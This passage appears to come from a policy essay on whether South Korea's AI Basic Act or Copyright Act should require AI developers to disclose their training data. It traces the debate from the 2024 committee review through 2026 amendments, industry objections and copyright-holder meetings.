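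The effect of Jeong's proposal would have depended on how detailed the list had to be. The Korea Copyright Commission, a public body, asked about this in a survey on AI, and CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, reproduced the questions in its reply. The commission offered several levels of detail: links to the websites used, the names of authors and works, or the names of datasets such as Common Crawl and Books3. A developer could name its datasets on one page, but the novelist would learn almost nothing from the name "Common Crawl". Naming every work in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, would be much harder, and many of those pages have no identifiable author. As the newspaper reports it, Jeong's request did not specify which level the ministry wanted.

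The duty would also have been hard to enforce. Article 40 and the provisions on fines cover only particular duties, so breaking a new rule in Article 31(4) would probably have carried no penalty unless the Assembly also amended those provisions.

### Kim Hyun's argument from Article 5

Kim Hyun called the addition unnecessary because, under Article 5, the AI Basic Act gives way to special provisions in other laws. If the Copyright Act required developers to publish their sources, they would have to do so regardless of the AI Basic Act. Article 5 also provides that later laws on AI should conform to the Act's purpose. This is unlikely to block a disclosure duty, because that purpose includes building trust in AI and an ordinary statute cannot stop the Assembly from passing another.

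Article 5 determines which of two rules applies, but in December 2024 the Copyright Act had no rule on disclosing training data. The article therefore leaves room for a disclosure duty without creating one. Kim Hyun's argument would also count against much of the rest of the bill. For example, another law could have required labels on deepfakes, but the Science Committee still included a labelling duty in the bill.

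A better version of the argument is that the disclosure duty belongs in the Copyright Act. Copyright is the culture ministry's field, and the Act already defines the rights that a list of training data would help protect. Writing the duty there would let the Assembly decide at the same time whether developers need permission to train on a work and what they owe for it. I think this is a reasonable case for waiting, provided somebody then writes the copyright provision.

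### What Han had settled

Yoo told the committee he had been notified that the culture ministry's opinion "was addressed". In English this could mean that the government had accepted the request or disposed of it, but the second reading fits better. If the government had accepted a disclosure duty, Yoo could have said so and supported the addition, and the final Act would presumably contain it. Han had most likely decided that the government would not seek the duty in this bill. He may have promised the culture ministry something in return, such as a later change to the Copyright Act, but the newspaper account doesn't mention this.

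Yoo added that Jeong seemed not to have followed "the proper hierarchy". A government can reasonably expect a bureau chief to keep to a position the acting president has settled, although Jeong may not have heard about a decision made only that morning. Yoo's complaint was about who could speak for the government, and he gave no reason why developers should or should not publish a list.

Kim Hyun's role is also unclear, because the Asia Business Daily identifies Kim only by party. In the reply, Kim sounded like a member of the Science Committee defending that committee's text. That would matter because only members of the Judiciary Committee could vote on the bill that morning. The official minutes should list who attended and in what capacity, but they would be less useful on Han's decision, which he made outside the committee.

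### Whether the committee could have added the duty

Adding a duty to disclose training data would have gone beyond a review of the bill's system and wording. The bill was consistent in requiring labels but not lists of training data, and no other statute depended on such a list.

The culture ministry could have made an argument about balance between laws, which the committee may consider. Authors cannot do much with their rights over copying under the Copyright Act if they cannot find out that their work was copied. But this problem existed before the AI Basic Act, and the bill did not make it worse. Whether to fix it by burdening developers with disclosure was a policy choice for the Science Committee or the committee responsible for copyright. Kim Hyun therefore reached the right result for the Judiciary Committee, though Article 5 was a poor reason for it.

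Supporters of the disclosure duty could still try to add it through an amendment in the plenary, where the limits on the Judiciary Committee do not apply. Thirty members of the Assembly can propose such an amendment.

### The case for and against a list

The main argument for disclosure is that without it, authors find out only by chance that their work was copied. The *Busan Ilbo* column *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란* (2026) gives the example of the American company Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A US court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement's list of about 480,000 works included 21 titles by Korean writers, among them the Nobel laureate Han Kang. The Literature Translation Institute of Korea notified the writers, who learned of the copying only because their books were part of the lawsuit. The list shows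 which pirated copies the company obtained, but does not prove that it trained a model on each of them.

The column also reports that foreign companies had asked to buy one copy of each title from Kyobo, a large Korean bookseller. Kyobo refused because it suspected they wanted the books for AI training. Nobody knows how many Korean books developers have obtained through other sellers.

CCIA opposes any general duty to record or disclose training data. It argues that nobody requires people to record what they read, that keeping records on this scale would be costly, and that a list could expose trade secrets. It also points out that website owners can already keep crawlers away with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should not collect.

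The comparison with human readers is weak, because a developer makes and stores copies on a scale that no reader does. Robots.txt does not help an author whose work is in a printed book or on a pirate site. The concerns about cost and trade secrets are more serious, especially for a small company competing with much larger ones, but they are strongest as objections to listing individual works. CCIA first calls record-keeping technically difficult and a few answers later calls it technically impossible. The first description seems closer, since the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, which is less than a full list.

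CCIA's remaining argument is that records would not help much because training on copyrighted works is fair use, which the law allows without permission. It relies on Article 35-5 of Korea's Copyright Act, which resembles the American rule. But the argument assumes that training is fair use, which is the point in dispute. The *Segye Ilbo*'s *종이책 스캔해 AI 모델 학습* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how Korean copyright law applies even to scanning lawfully bought books for training. A court can clear that up only if an author sues, and the author must first know about the use.

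A payment scheme could make individual lists less important. 염 (2026), in a law-journal article on compensation for text and data mining, proposes a levy-like payment based on what AI systems produce. Developers could pay it without first tracing each work. Dividing the money among authors would still require some information about whose work the models had used.

### The dispute after the Act passed

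The culture ministry kept its position, so Han's decision had evidently covered only the bill and not the ministry's wider view. In June 2025 the same official, there spelled Jung Hyang-mi, told the news service MLex that developers of large language models should face binding disclosure requirements. Choonsik Yoo (2025), in *AI-data disclosure needed, but how to enforce it undecided*, reports that the ministry had not decided whether to seek a change in the law to impose them. Jung also said that an early revision of the Copyright Act, the other law to which Kim Hyun's argument pointed, had become less likely, largely because the debate abroad had shifted.

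The Assembly's December 2025 amendment of the AI Basic Act did not take up the request. According to MLex (2025), the amendment combined nine bills and mostly gave a legal basis to plans the government had already announced. Its new definition of training data can settle what the Act's rules on such data cover, but it does not require anyone to publish anything. The amended Act's official headings, listed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), still show a general article on training-data policy but none on copyright or disclosure.

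On 15 January 2026, a week before the Act took effect, the National AI Strategy Committee brought the two sides together in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds* describes a two-hour meeting that was mostly about permission and payment. The committee divided the problem by type of work:

- For news, books, music and other works with known owners and an existing market, developers should negotiate before using them. The committee said that "use first, compensate later" would not apply.
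- For works without a known owner or a market, such as many online posts, the government would help owners refuse and promote the use of works whose owners had not refused.
- Some uses that serve the public interest should count as fair use. The committee's example was the science ministry's project to build independent Korean AI models.

Jung Jaehong of the Korea Broadcasting Writers Association objected that fair use was becoming a pretext for taking "assets stored in my own vault". Kim Siyul of the Korean Publishers Association wanted proper payment and said that the discussion of fair use had paid too little attention to copyright holders. Park Yeonjeong of the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association said that smaller companies could not realistically get permission for every work. Cho Younggi, who represented internet companies, doubted that anyone would agree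 to a government formula for compensation.

The committee's plan partly depends on a duty to disclose training data, but the newspaper does not report any discussion of one. Without disclosure, an owner who refuses permission cannot easily check whether a developer respected the refusal. A publisher who is supposed to negotiate in advance also cannot easily check whether a company that never got in touch used its work.

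The culture ministry said at the meeting that it would prepare a revision of the Copyright Act by the second quarter of 2026 and publish standard contracts for AI training by the third. The contracts are late. ZDNet Korea's *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련* (2026) reports that the ministry released two drafts on 23 November, one for licensing works and one for transferring copyright, and planned to issue final versions by the end of the year. The contracts should make deals easier for companies that want them, but they don't help authors whose work developers have used without permission.

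Revisions to the Copyright Act were also still under discussion in November. The Korea Copyright Commission planned a conference on the subject for the 20th, and the agenda included a new right for performers against digital imitation, according to ZDNet Korea's *한국저작권위원회, AI시대 저작권법 개정 논의* (2026). No duty to disclose training data appears to have become law by then.

Lawmakers and ministries have meanwhile done more to increase the supply of data. In August 2026 the Assembly amended the personal information law to allow some use of personal data for AI development in the public interest, as PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) announced. On 13 October the cabinet approved changes to the AI Basic Act that open up training data made in government projects. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reports that this data must go to a shared platform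 called AI Hub. A bill by Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party would go further by stating in the Act that developers may use training data that is not personal information. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes it among nine amendment bills from that summer and mentions none on disclosure. Copyrighted novels are mostly not personal information, so if Lee's bill passes, Article 5 may matter again, this time to copyright holders, who would rely on it to argue that the Copyright Act's rules still come first.

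The government prefers to amend existing laws before writing new ones, a principle that the National AI Strategy Committee adopted on 6 November (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). A disclosure duty would therefore probably go into either the Copyright Act or the AI Basic Act, the choice that divided Jeong and Kim Hyun in 2024. The culture ministry also announced a disclosure plan in November, but it was for creators. Under the proposal described in ZDNet Korea's *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록* (2026), people registering a copyright would have to state whether they had used generative AI and how much.
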